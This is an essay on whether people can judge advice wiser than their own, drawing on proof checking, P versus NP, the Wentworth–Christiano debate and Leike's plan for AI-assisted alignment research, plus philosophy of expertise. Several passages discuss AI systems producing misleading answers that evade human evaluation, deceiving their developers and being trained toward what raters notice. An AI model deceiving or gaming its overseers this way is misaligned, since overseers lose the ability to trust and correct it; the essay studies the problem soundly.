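# Can People Recognize Advice Wiser Than They Could Have Produced Themselves?

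## What it means to recognize wiser advice

People ask doctors, lawyers, older relatives and now AI systems for advice, usually because they expect the adviser to see something they have missed. But can a person tell that advice is wise if they could not have come up with it? Philosophers have argued about this since antiquity, and psychologists have tested parts of it in experiments. It also matters to AI companies, which train and test their systems partly by asking people which of two answers is better. If people can't judge answers that are more than a little better than their own, those ratings will stop being useful once the systems surpass the people giving them.

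In mathematics, people can judge work they could not have done. On December 2, 2026, the AI company Anthropic posted a five-page paper whose only author was its model Claude. The paper settles the invariant subspace problem, which *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (Antipov, 2026) traces to the 1930s. The problem concerns operators, which are rules for moving every point of a space while respecting addition and scaling. In a space with finitely many dimensions and complex coordinates, every operator keeps the points of at least one line on that line. The problem is whether every bounded operator on Hilbert space, the infinite-dimensional setting that matters most for physics, similarly maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero point and the whole space. Claude's paper proves that the answer is no by constructing an operator with no such subspace.

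According to *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), a post on the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal research model found a proof for the invariant subspace problem on November 14. Anthropic's researchers then read and confirmed the proof and worked with Claude on the wording. Specialists had tried for decades to settle the question. In January 2013 Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof that the answer was yes, but withdrew it after a gap was found within days.

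Anthropic also released the proof in Lean, a proof assistant that accepts a theorem only if each step of its proof follows from the steps before it. Lean needs every step, however trivial, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. Outsiders could therefore repeat the check. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) rebuilt the proof from its source files and ran it through three separate checking programs, all of which accepted it. To confirm that a checker could reject a proof, the audit also withheld one of the three standard axioms this proof relies on, and the checker rejected it.

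People still have to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians meant by the question, because no program can confirm this. Matemáticas y sus fronteras notes that Anthropic's own files list small mismatches between the paper and the Lean version, such as an extra factor of two in one estimate. The auditors went through the formal definitions one by one to make sure that the theorem concerned Hilbert space, because mathematicians had known since the 1980s that the answer was no in the wider family of Banach spaces. Reading a statement closely takes training, but far less than finding the proof.

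People can even check a result that they barely understand. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis and released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. The volunteers who maintain Lean's mathematical library certified it a day later, according to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had confirmed that the formal statement was the right one, that the code compiled and proved that statement, and that several independent checkers accepted it. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, points out that these checks "do not explain the proof", whose written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge and another Claude model also found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 problem about polynomial maps, that fitted into 216 characters,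 according to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*. A patient student can check all of it by computing one determinant, seeing that it is constant, and finding two points that the map sends to the same place.

Chess offers an example that needs no mathematics. In Paris in 1858, the American master Paul Morphy finished a game against two aristocratic amateurs, who were playing as a team, by giving away his queen. Few beginners would consider the move, but any beginner can verify that it forces checkmate. The queen gives check, Black's only legal reply is to capture it with a knight, and moving the knight opens a file for Morphy's rook to deliver checkmate. Strong players also make many moves that nobody can justify by going through the replies like this, and most advice is more like those moves than like Morphy's.

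### An everyday dilemma

Imagine a 54-year-old woman who works in a city government's payroll office. Her father, a widower with Parkinson's disease, lives four hours away and has fallen twice since the autumn. She is thinking of resigning and moving in with him. Her job is secure, and her pension will be much larger if she stays another six years. Her brother lives near their father but does little to help. She writes to two friends whose judgment she respects.

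One friend tells her to keep her job for now. She should take whatever unpaid leave the city allows, spend it at her father's house, and find out what he needs and whether he wants her there, since she is only guessing at both. Parkinson's can last many years, and a carer who runs out of money at 60 won't be able to help him. Before she gives up anything, her brother should agree to pay for some of the care.

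The other friend tells her to go. Her father can still walk and hold a conversation, and the years she would spend earning the larger pension are the best she has left with him. She can live on less than she thinks. She should agree with her brother to review the arrangement in a year, so that she does not drift into a decade of caring that she never chose.

A careful reader could defend either reply. A phone call can confirm the pension rules, the terms of unpaid leave and the price of home help, and a reply that got these wrong would be weaker. But even if both friends have their facts right, she still has to decide how to weigh money at 70 against time with her father now, and what she owes her brother, her father and herself. No agreed set of steps leads from the facts to an answer, so even a patient outsider couldn't check either friend's conclusion line by line.

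Waiting will not show her which advice was wiser either. She will live only one of the two lives, and luck will affect how her choice looks. If her father dies in the spring, leaving the job will seem wise; if he lives another twelve years, it may seem ruinous. The advice was the same in both cases, and neither friend could have known which would happen. Her own later view is also an uncertain guide, because years of caring for a parent can change what a person thinks matters.

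Another difference is that a proof states all its grounds, while much of what supports a piece of advice stays in the adviser's head. The online essay *Generating vs Recognizing* gives the example of a friend who thinks back over occasions that went well, notices that each began with a good introduction, and advises always starting with a strong handshake. The friend can test this advice against those memories, but the listener doesn't have them, finds the advice dull and forgets it. Sound advice can fail to persuade an intelligent person for this reason alone.

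### Producing, checking and recognizing

*Producing* means coming up with an answer or advice oneself; writers on AI usually call it generation. *Checking*, which they call verification, means establishing by a reliable procedure whether an answer is right. The researchers who read Claude's proof were checking, and a beginner who plays through Morphy's last moves is also checking.

*Recognizing* is the broader ability to judge correctly that one answer is better than another, with or without a procedure that settles it. Experts do this often. In October 2026 an AI system proposed a method for multiplying large numbers that would be faster than most specialists had thought possible. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, the mathematician Harvey (2026) called the claimed speed plausible but wrote, "I have not checked most of the details". He relied on his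 long familiarity with the subject. If his judgment was correct, he recognized a good result without checking most of its details.

A *rater* is a person who scores advice or chooses between pieces of advice, whether or not the advice is addressed to them. The woman is a rater when she compares her friends' letters, and so is a stranger whom a company pays to compare two chatbot replies to her question. An *answer key* is a way to establish which answer is right without relying on the raters, such as Lean for proofs.

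*Wise advice* is advice that serves a person's real interests, and those of others affected, over time, given their situation, their values and what cannot be known. By this definition, advice can be wise even if the person dislikes it or it turns out badly through no fault of the adviser. Two different replies can also be equally wise, and a rater who picks either one has made no mistake, so it makes sense to ask whether the rater recognized the wiser reply only when one is wiser than the other.

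### Ranking, accepting and trusting

Recognizing wiser advice may refer to any of three tasks. The simplest to study is ranking. The rater sees two answers side by side, has no stake in either, and chooses the better one. AI companies collect many of these judgments.

Accepting an answer one disagrees with is harder. Suppose the woman has already decided to resign when the letter advising her to wait arrives. To accept the advice, she has to rank her friend's answer above her own, even though she finds her own reasons convincing. She cannot tell from the disagreement alone who is mistaken, because better advice and bad advice will both seem wrong to her at first. Harvey was in a similar position, since his field had widely believed that the older speed record could not be beaten. He changed his mind after long discussions with an AI model that helped him understand the new algorithm, whereas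 most people have far less help in working through a letter from a friend.

Choosing whom to trust means judging the adviser and taking the answer on that person's authority. This can badly mislead a sensible person, as the invariant subspace problem shows. In *On the invariant subspace problem in Hilbert spaces* (2023), Per Enflo claimed to prove that the answer was yes, but Claude's paper proves the opposite. Enflo had built one of the operators that settled the question for Banach spaces, so an outsider going by reputation would probably have sided with him. With a formal proof available, nobody has to weigh reputations. *Go Check Yourself* observes that the two results cannot both hold and that the checkers accept Claude's. The woman has no such proof to check. She can ask how each friend's past advice worked out, or whether either has something to gain, and that may be the best evidence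 she will get.

A person can be good at one of these tasks and bad at another. Someone may rank advice on strangers' dilemmas well and still never change their own mind, and someone who judges arguments poorly may be very good at telling which advisers are honest.

### Two hypotheses

We can make a numerical prediction about ranking. Suppose advice on some subject can be scored for quality, and let a rater's own level, *r*, be the quality of the advice they would produce. The rater then chooses between two answers, both with scores above *r*.

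One hypothesis is that judging advice takes the same skill as producing it. On this view, the woman could see why one letter is wiser only if she could have written it herself. In the simplest version, a rater at level *r* sees quality accurately only up to *r*, so an answer of quality *q* appears to have quality min(*q*, *r*). A rater at level 5 sees answers at 7 and 9 as equally good, so the rater has to guess between them and will be right 50% of the time over many such pairs.

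The rival hypothesis is that judging is easier than producing. *Generating vs Recognizing* argues this for proofs and ideas, but whether it holds generally is disputed. On this view, the rater at level 5 can often see that the level 9 answer is better than the level 7 answer, and accuracy stays well above 50% even though the rater could have produced neither.

The two hypotheses make different predictions only when both answers are above the rater's level. If the answers are at levels 3 and 7, a rater at level 5 chooses correctly under either hypothesis, because even a rater who sees the 7 as a 5 still ranks it above the 3. An experiment that mixes such pairs with the harder ones can therefore produce high accuracy without showing which hypothesis is right.

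The *recognition range* is how far above their own level a rater can still pick the better of two answers more often than chance. To measure it, an experimenter would move both answers up the scale together, keeping the gap between them fixed, and find where accuracy falls to 50%. The gap must stay fixed because a 9 is easier to tell from a 6 than from an 8, so pairs with wider gaps would make a rater's range look longer. If judging is the same skill as producing, the range is zero. The same person's range may well differ by subject. A nurse might have a long range on questions about the father's care and none on pensions.

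A rater can beat chance and still be poor at recognizing wiser advice. A rater who guesses on 100 pairs will get about 50 right, give or take 5, so a score of 60 is decent evidence of some ability. A rater who scores 52% over 10,000 pairs has almost certainly done better than guessing, but still chooses the worse advice 48% of the time. Accuracy can also fall below 50%. A rater who favors whichever answer sounds more like their own will reliably choose the worse one when the better one is less like what they would have written.

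A convincing test needs to measure the rater's own skill at giving advice. The most direct method is to have raters answer the question themselves before they see the two replies, then grade their answers by the same standard as the replies. Raters answer first so that they can't borrow from the replies. Education or professional rank is a weaker substitute, because it may have little to do with skill at the particular task.

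The test also needs a measure of the advice's quality that does not come from the raters. If the raters' preferences define which advice is better, the raters will always recognize the better advice. A panel of respected judges helps only up to a point, because the judges are raters too, and nobody knows whether the advice lies within their own recognition range. Mathematics and chess avoid this problem because they have answer keys. The woman's question has none, so researchers must either study tasks with known answers and argue that the results carry over to advice, or study advice itself and accept a weaker measure of what was wise.

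## Is checking advice easier than producing it?

A clerk has 20 unpaid invoices, each for a different amount, and one bank transfer from a customer who forgot to say which invoices it covers. Each invoice is either covered or not, so there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible groups that might add up to the transfer. Trying one group every second without a break, the clerk would need about 12 days to try them all. But if the customer says the transfer was for invoices 3, 8, 11 and 17, the clerk can check this by adding four numbers.

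Computer scientists call this the subset sum problem and know shortcuts for it. The clerk could split the invoices into two piles of ten, work out all 1,024 possible totals for each pile, and then look for a total from each pile that together equal the transfer. That takes about 2,000 totals instead of a million. But the work still grows very fast. With 100 invoices, each pile would have over a quadrillion totals, while adding up a proposed group would take at most 99 additions. For decades nobody found a general method whose work grew more slowly than this. *Subset Sum via Partial Match* (Ye and Li, 2026) presents one, but the improvement is tiny. For *n* invoices, the work grows as 2 to the power 0.499999*n*, compared with 2 to the power 0.5*n* for the old method.

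NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is yes. "Quickly" here means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of problems that a computer can also solve quickly. In *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, Basu and Sabin (2026) illustrate the difference with Sudoku, where finding the solution can take great effort but checking a completed puzzle takes seconds. They report that most computer scientists believe P and NP are different. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the larger example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300, but checking one group means looking up 44,850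 pairs, which a computer does almost instantly.

Nobody has proved that P and NP differ. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence that they do at 96%. He had earlier lowered it from 97% to 95% after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption about how hard certain NP problems are to solve. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that OpenAI's paper gives a method for a central NP problem that is faster than the hypothesis allowed, but not fast enough to put the problem in P. So the gap between finding and checking solutions has turned out to be smaller than many experts assumed, but nobody has shown that there is no gap.

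Even a proof that P and NP differ would be of little help to the woman with the two letters, because it would concern how effort grows in the hardest cases. Fortnow points out that P and NP could differ even if ordinary software solved every case anyone cares about. The clerk also knows that an answer is correct exactly when it matches the transfer, whereas the woman cannot write down any such condition for the right decision about her father.

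### Problems chosen because they are easy to check

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth (2022) argued in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that P and NP don't show that checking is easier than producing in general, though people who know about them often draw that conclusion. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so Wentworth wrote that we can learn from it only that "among problems for which verification is easy, verification is easier than generation".

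His counterexample uses computer programs, some of which finish and some of which run forever. Writing a program that finishes is easy, since one line that prints a word will do. But in 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can check whether any given program finishes, as Scientific American's *Why is Turing's halting problem unsolvable?* explains. A common version of the argument supposes that such a procedure exists. A programmer could then write a program that runs the procedure on its own code, then runs forever if the procedure predicts it will finish and stops if the procedure predicts it will run forever. The procedure would be wrong about this program, so it could not be general.

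In the comments on Wentworth's post, most critics accepted the mathematics but disputed its relevance. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, compared the example to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches takes precise instruments and a decision about what "tall" means, but the customer can ask for a taller one instead. Similarly, someone who asks for a program that eventually stops might receive one that stops only if it finds a contradiction in ordinary arithmetic. Whether it stops depends on whether arithmetic is consistent, but the customer can ask for a different program without settling that question.

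Another commenter pointed out that Turing's result rules out a single method that works on every program, but a person checking a piece of work has to judge only that piece. Anyone can see that a simple one-line program finishes. A customer can also require the producer to supply a proof with the program and reject any proof that is too hard to follow, which is roughly how mathematicians use Lean.

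These replies work less well against another example from the same discussion. A computer can produce a number that is the product of exactly two primes by picking two large primes and multiplying them. Someone who receives only the product has to factor it to check it, which takes far longer with any published method if the number is large enough. But if the producer also supplies the two primes, checking is easy. Advisers can likewise make their advice easier to check by giving their reasons, as far as they can put them into words.

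The woman can use Christiano's approach. If she can't follow one friend's reasoning, she can write back and ask for a clearer explanation or a simpler plan. She will then also reject good advice whose merits she can't see. A customer who wants a program that finishes loses nothing by this, because one simple program is as good as another. But if the wisest course for the woman is one she can't check, rejecting everything she can't check guarantees that she won't take it.

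Wentworth replied to Christiano that asking again only works when the checker notices a difficulty. Somebody who wants to deceive the checker will look for an answer that seems fine but isn't. He argued that reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem; if a missed error meant a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano replied that in that case nobody would feel competent to write papers either.

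They then turned to security flaws in software. Christiano granted that finding a hidden flaw is very hard, because an attacker can put all their effort into one spot while the defender has to search everywhere. But he thought people can usually confirm a flaw once someone has pointed it out. He had looked at results from the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants write harmful code that looks innocent, and found that laypeople could recognize the trick fairly quickly when shown it. Debate and other aids for people who judge AI systems are based on the same hope. Wentworth doubted that the examples proved much, since flaws that people fail to recognize even when shown them would rarely be listed as examples. He also called juries notoriously unreliable at judging lawyers' arguments.

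Christiano's last reply was that software allows a test that does not depend on anyone's judgment. If Alice claims to have found a security hole and nobody can follow her reasoning, she can prove her point by breaking in. This is a good answer for software, but it only partly applies to advice. A critic who says that the first friend has misread the leave policy can produce the policy, but there is no similar way to prove that the friend cares too much about money.

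### Delegating work to AI systems

The argument mattered to these researchers because some of them hoped to hand over part of their own job to AI. Jan Leike led a team at OpenAI that worked on making AI systems act as people intend. He planned to have AI systems do most of this research and have people evaluate the results, which depended on evaluation being easier than doing the research. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike (2022) argued that evaluating something is generally easier than producing it, and gave everyday examples. Most spectators can see who is winning a football match they could never play in. Shoppers can compare smartphones they couldn't build. Companies judge employees with a small fraction of the effort the employees put into their jobs.

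His most detailed example was NeurIPS, a large AI conference. Writing a paper for it takes more than 1,000 hours by his estimate, while four reviewers spend perhaps 12 hours on it in total. When the conference had separate committees judge the same papers, they agreed on acceptance or rejection 77% of the time. But the conference accepts only about a quarter of submissions, and two committees that accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree about 62% of the time. The reviewers clearly respond to something in the papers, but their agreement can't show that it is quality, because they may share the same tastes and blind spots.

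Leike himself listed exceptions. People can write their own signature more easily than they can tell whether a squiggle is their signature. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't tell without laboratory equipment whether a pill contains what the label lists, and he noted that low-quality products often flood such markets. He also warned that answers designed to mislead may be much harder to evaluate than honest ones, and left open how much easier evaluation is when the evaluator can't try something out. In a 2023 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, he claimed only that evaluation is easier "for a lot of tasks that we care about".

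Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, disagreed that checking is generally easier than producing. He described looking at things around the house, such as a keyboard, a water bottle, a chair and a refrigerator. He claimed that researching any one of them in depth would usually reveal faults that make the owner's life worse and would have been worth paying to fix. Buyers don't notice these faults, so the manufacturer has no reason to remove them. He and Christiano had argued at length about one case, the single-hose portable air conditioner. It blows hot air out of the window through the hose, and because that air comes from the room, warm outdoor air leaks in through gaps around doors and windows to replace it. The owner feels the cold air coming out of the front and has no reason to think about the warm air leaking in.

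Under the same post, Wentworth gave the example of a contractor who delivers a large chunk of code for an app. The customer can try the app, but that won't reveal security holes. Formal verification tools, which prove things about programs, are meant to find them, but the customer first has to specify exactly what the code should do. Wentworth thought this would often be as much work as writing the code. He expected AI systems to produce work that is likewise fine in every respect people know how to check but bad in others.

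Much of the dispute confused two claims, that checking is easier than producing and that checking is easy. One critic replied that Wentworth had attacked the second. Faults that a refrigerator's buyer missed count against the first claim only if the buyer could more easily have built a better refrigerator. Another commenter had no idea how to make a pepper grinder but could tell that one grinds pepper. A third reported that, unlike Wentworth, they mostly discovered clever features when they learned more about popular products. Nobody in the discussion had checked a random sample of household goods, and Wentworth agreed that his claim was testable but very costly to test.

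Wentworth replied that a single property people can't check can be enough to cause disaster. If an AI system must not deceive its developers, and they can't check whether it does, being able to check everything else helps little. This argument is strong where one hidden fault ruins everything, but weak for most advice, where hidden faults only make things somewhat worse. Still, a letter that persuades someone to give up a pension on a false assumption comes close to the disastrous case.

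One commenter thought neither side could be right in general, because the answer depends on the size of the question. Reviewing a colleague's finished code was much faster than writing it, but judging whether the colleague had built the right feature took knowledge of the whole project, and judging whether the company was going in the right direction was harder still. The commenter added that people are often unsure whether their own big decisions, such as moving countries or changing jobs, were good even after making them. The woman can probably judge her friend's suggestion about unpaid leave faster than she could have thought of it, but whether to leave her job at all is one of these big decisions, because it concerns her whole life.

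### How advice scores on Wei's list

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), lists five properties that make a task easy to verify: people agree on what a good solution is, they can check a solution within seconds, they can check many solutions at once, the check tracks quality closely, and people can use it to rank solutions by quality. Wei's "law" is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. The proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 fit this law well. The clerk's invoices meet every condition except the last, because a group of invoices either matches the transfer or doesn't.

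Advice about the father does badly on *agreed truth*, although people agree more about which advice is bad than about which is best. Nearly everyone would reject a letter telling the woman to resign tonight without asking her father. Careful readers might still disagree about which of her friends' letters is wiser, and comparisons like that matter for finding out whether people recognize advice wiser than their own.

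On *speed*, checking the facts in a letter takes a phone call or two, but checking the results of its advice takes decades, since one of the things at stake is how much money she will have when she is 70. On *scale*, a company can have raters score thousands of letters in a day, but those scores are opinions about the advice. Checking the advice by its results would take a separate life for every letter.

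The *noise* is severe. Suppose that wise advice on some question leads to a good result 60% of the time and mediocre advice 50% of the time, which would be a valuable difference. To detect it reliably, researchers would need to follow about 390 people who took the wise advice and another 390 who took the mediocre advice. The woman has only her own case. If she initially thought the letter she followed was equally likely to be wise or mediocre, a good result should raise her confidence that it was wise from 50% to only about 55%.

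*Graded quality* is formally available because a rater can always give a letter of advice a mark out of ten, but the marks are only as good as the rater's judgment. If judging advice takes the same skill as producing it, a rater will give the same mark to any two letters above their own level.

Wei also noted that people can make a task easier to check by doing work in advance. Programmers write test cases, for example, after which anyone can check a new piece of code in seconds. An expert in municipal pensions could do part of this for advice by writing down the rules on early retirement and unpaid leave once, and raters could then check any number of letters against them. This would greatly improve fact-checking but wouldn't reduce the noise in the results. Wei's example of a claim that is easy to make and slow to verify is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which would take years to test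 on a general population. Advice to the woman would be harder to test this way, because few people share her circumstances and fewer still share her values as well.

### Credence goods and the road not taken

Economists have studied buyers in a similar position. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished qualities that a buyer can inspect before paying, such as the style of a dress, from those a buyer discovers only by using the product, such as the taste of canned tuna. Michael Darby and Edi Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added qualities that buyers cannot judge even after normal use. Their example was the removal of an appendix, which is worthwhile only if the appendix is diseased, but the patient feels the same afterward either way. Economists now call such goods and services *credence goods* because buyers have to take their quality on trust.

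Darby and Karni studied how sellers use this advantage. Surgeons and mechanics often diagnose a problem and then charge to fix it, so they can profit from recommending unnecessary work. If a mechanic replaces a gearbox that had nothing wrong with it, the car will still run well, and its owner may even be grateful. Leike's example of nutritional supplements is similar, because people who take them can judge them only by how they feel.

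Advice on a large decision is often a credence good in a stronger sense. A pathologist can examine the appendix and a laboratory can analyze the pill, so somebody could pay to get the missing information. But no expert can find out how the woman's life would have gone if she had followed the other letter, which is what she needs to know. Economists and statisticians call this unseen result the counterfactual.

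Even an obvious failure may not show that the advice was bad. In another of Wentworth's examples, 100 workers each make one part of an expensive product that gets only one launch, and the launch fails. A worker who made a single connector cannot tell, even in hindsight, whether that connector was at fault. If the woman moves in with her father and things go badly, the cause could be the advice, her brother, the disease, or how she carried out the plan.

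People can check a lot of advice by trying it. Someone who follows a recipe finds out that evening whether it was any good. A runner can try a coach's tip for a month, drop it for a month and compare. Advice becomes a credence good, meaning its quality is hard to judge even after use, when people take it only once, its results come slowly and have many causes, and taking it closes off the alternative. Questions about careers, marriage and caring for a parent usually have all of these features, and these are also the questions on which people most want advice from someone wiser.

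An adviser whose only feedback is what recipients notice will tend to get better at what recipients notice. Manufacturers are in that position in Wentworth's account of household goods. So is a company that trains a chatbot on ratings people give minutes after reading its answers. If raters can tell whether a reply is clear, kind and factually correct, training will push replies toward those qualities. The ratings won't reward better judgment about whether to resign unless raters can recognize that too.

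### What the woman can check

Most letters of advice contain some parts the recipient can check and others nobody can. The woman could sort her friends' letters as follows.

| Part of the advice | Can she check it? | Example from the letters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facts | Yes, usually quickly | How much unpaid leave the city allows |
| Consistency | Yes, by careful reading | Whether a plan undermines its own safeguards |
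| Omitted options | Yes, once someone names one; nobody can show that the list is complete | Moving her father closer to her |
| Forecasts | In part: how often something happens, but not whether it will happen to her | How long her father will be able to walk |
| Weighing of values | No agreed procedure exists | Money at 70 against time with her father now |
| What would have happened otherwise | No | Her life if she had followed the other letter |

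The friend who tells her to go also tells her to review the arrangement after a year. By then she will have given up her payroll job, and although she could leave her father's house, she might not get the job back. The review therefore protects her much less than the letter implies. She could find this problem by checking the letter for consistency, even if she couldn't write a better one, and she could certainly see it if her other friend pointed it out.

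Omitted options work the way Christiano described for security flaws. Neither friend mentions that her father could move to her city, or that she could ask to work part time. Thinking of these may take some imagination, but once someone mentions them, she can see that they are real possibilities and that the letters left them out. She can't confirm that nothing else is missing, because she would have to rule out every option nobody has thought of.

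She can partly check a letter's assumptions about her values. For example, she can notice if it wrongly assumes that she enjoys her job. But knowing what she wants now doesn't settle how much weight each thing deserves. Wentworth made this point about buying a refrigerator. Even if an AI system gave a customer a mathematical proof that one model was best by the customer's own long-term values, the customer couldn't tell whether the proof made the right assumptions about those values. Mathematicians who check a Lean proof can compare its formal statement with definitions they already share, but a person's long-term values aren't written down anywhere to compare against.

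If one letter gets the pension rules wrong or depends on a safeguard that won't work, the woman has good reason to prefer the other, even though she could not have written either. If both letters pass every check, she has to choose based on the parts she cannot check, or decide which friend is the better judge of such things. Philosophers have proposed several tests for identifying the better judge.

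## Philosophers on how a novice can identify someone wiser

The idea that some people can recognize good advice without being able to produce it is very old. In *Works and Days*, the Greek poet Hesiod wrote that the best man works everything out for himself, that the man who listens to good advice is also good, and that the man who can do neither is useless. Aristotle quoted these lines in the *Nicomachean Ethics* to explain who could benefit from his lectures. He thought students of ethics first needed a good upbringing, which taught them that certain things are right even if they couldn't yet say why.

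In *The Prince*, Machiavelli divided minds in the same way. Some understand by themselves, others appreciate what someone else has understood, and the rest do neither. His example was Pandolfo Petrucci, the ruler of Siena, who had a very able minister named Antonio da Venafro. Machiavelli reasoned that if Pandolfo did not have the best kind of mind, he must at least have had the next best, since he knew good work from bad. But a ruler can also appoint one good minister by luck.

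In the next chapter Machiavelli seems to take this back. He calls it an unfailing rule that "a prince who is not wise himself will never take good advice". The one exception is a prince who happens to hand everything over to a single prudent man, who will soon take the state from him. If the prince consults several advisers, each will think of his own interests, and the prince won't know how to reconcile their advice. The two chapters are consistent if a prince who can appreciate good advice but not produce it still counts as wise. Even so, combining conflicting advice takes more skill than approving of one good minister, and the woman with two sensible letters that contradict each other needs this further skill.

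In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates raises a more basic doubt about whether anyone can tell a real doctor from a pretender. The obvious method is to question the person about health and disease, but only somebody who knows medicine can judge the answers, so it seems that only a doctor can recognize a doctor. If the same is true of wisdom, people can't recognize advice wiser than they could have produced themselves. But Socrates considers only this method, and a patient who knows no medicine can still ask how the doctor's other patients are doing.

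### Goldman's five sources of evidence

In *Experts*, Alvin Goldman (2001) applied Plato's problem to a novice who hears two supposed experts disagree. He was answering John Hardwig, who had argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is always blind. Goldman agreed that the novice usually lacks the expert's reasons for a conclusion, but thought the novice could still have grounds to believe that one expert's reasons are better than the other's. He listed five possible sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts who agree with each, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records.

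Goldman divided the evidence from experts' arguments into two kinds. A novice who understands an argument's premises and sees that they support its conclusion has a direct reason to believe it, but many premises will be beyond a novice. Indirect evidence requires less knowledge. If one expert answers every point the other makes, while the second never replies, the novice can infer that the first probably knows more. Goldman warned that speed and polish are much weaker signs, because good debaters and coached witnesses also have them.

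The woman could use this method by sending each friend the other's letter. If the friend who told her to stay points out that she may not get her payroll job back after a year, and the friend who told her to go has no answer, she has learned something. But the method works best on factual points, where one side runs out of replies. Someone arguing about how much a father's last years are worth can always find another reply, so the last to speak may just be the more stubborn. The method also penalizes an adviser who has good judgment but explains it poorly.

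Goldman showed that *numbers* can be worthless as a guide to who is right. Suppose the woman thinks it equally likely that she should stay or go, and that any friend she asks gets such questions right 70% of the time. If one friend says she should stay, her confidence in staying should rise from 50% to 70%. If another friend reaches the same view independently, it should rise to about 84%. If the other friend only repeats what the first one thinks, it should remain at 70%. It should also remain at 70% if he repeats it only some of the time, as long as he is no more likely to do so when the view is right than when it is wrong. Five followers of one guru therefore count as one person, and two independent friends who disagree with them should outweigh all five.

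This is a serious problem for advice about life, because friends usually share a background. If everyone she asks grew up in the same town and church, their agreement that a daughter belongs with her father may reflect one opinion they all inherited. She would learn more from agreement between people who had little in common.

Goldman counted *credentials* as another form of agreement, since people award a degree when the student has mastered what they consider basic. A degree is therefore only as reliable as the field that awards it. Goldman cited the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued in 1994 that the real expertise of mental health professionals was doubtful despite their many qualifications. This is troubling here because a therapist is one of the few licensed people the woman might ask about a family decision.

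Some philosophers think their training is a credential in ethics. Lohmar (2021), in *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers*, argues that moral philosophers are more reliable on moral questions than the average person because they spend more time on these questions, reason more carefully, know the existing arguments and face criticism from colleagues. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, found that the vast majority believe in moral expertise and think that philosophical training helps people acquire it. But they disagreed about what that expertise consists of, and they were judging their own profession. The woman also needs help with more than the morality of her choice, and a professor who knows the arguments about duties to parents may know little about whether brothers who promise money are likely to send it.

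Evidence of *interests and biases* is often the easiest for a novice to get. Goldman cited a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Machiavelli also recommended this test and thought it never failed. In his view, a prince could never trust a minister who put his own profit before the prince's.

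The woman should discount advice from her brother, who would save money and trouble if she moved in. Her friends have subtler interests. A friend who gave up a career to look after a parent may want to believe that it was right, and a friend who didn't may want to believe the opposite. She can use this evidence to decide whom to discount, but not to identify who is wise, because a person with no stake in her decision may also not understand it. The evidence also works poorly when a whole field or community shares a bias, as Goldman noted, because then she has no unbiased adviser for comparison.

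Goldman thought track records might be the novice's best evidence. His example was an eclipse predicted for Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could not tell whether the prediction was right, but anyone standing in the street there on that day will know. If an astronomer keeps making predictions that nobody else can judge until they prove correct, a novice can infer that the astronomer has some expertise. Similarly, people who can't repair a car can see that it runs after a mechanic has worked on it. Goldman added that people with proven records can vouch for others, so a few good records can support trust in many more experts. But he admitted that novices often can't get this information. Jurors, for example, can't investigate the expert witnesses.

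Luck also makes a friend's track record on big decisions less reliable. Suppose again that wise advice leads to a good result 60% of the time and mediocre advice 50%. If ten people had followed each friend's advice and the woman knew how they had fared, the wiser friend would have the better record only about 59% of the time. The other friend would have the better record 25% of the time, and they would tie in the rest. Few friends have advised even ten people on decisions this large, although an AI system could advise thousands.

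She also has to decide which results were good. Everyone in Santa Fe will agree on whether the sky went dark, but if a cousin took a friend's advice and ended up poorer, single and content, the result is good by some standards and bad by others. Track records are more useful for the parts of advice that are forecasts. If one friend has often been right about which relatives would keep their promises, the woman has good reason to trust that friend's prediction about whether her brother will pay.

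### Cognitive islands

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, asked which subjects leave a novice with no useful evidence of who the experts are. A subject is "subtle" if it has no test whose results a novice can read. Axe-throwing isn't subtle, because anyone can see whether the axe hits the target. Neither is aeronautical engineering, because planes rarely crash, and someone who trusts the field for this reason can also trust its licenses. Particle physics is subtle, but a novice can see that nuclear reactors work and that the engineers who build them rely on particle physicists. Nguyen calls a subtle subject with no such link to one with a visible test a *cognitive island*, where people must already have expertise to find the experts.

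Nguyen thought that morality and art were likely islands. Wise moral advice leads to good choices, but an immoral person won't recognize them as good. He called a subject that is almost an island a cognitive swamp, and suggested high-end finance as an example because outsiders find it so hard to check.

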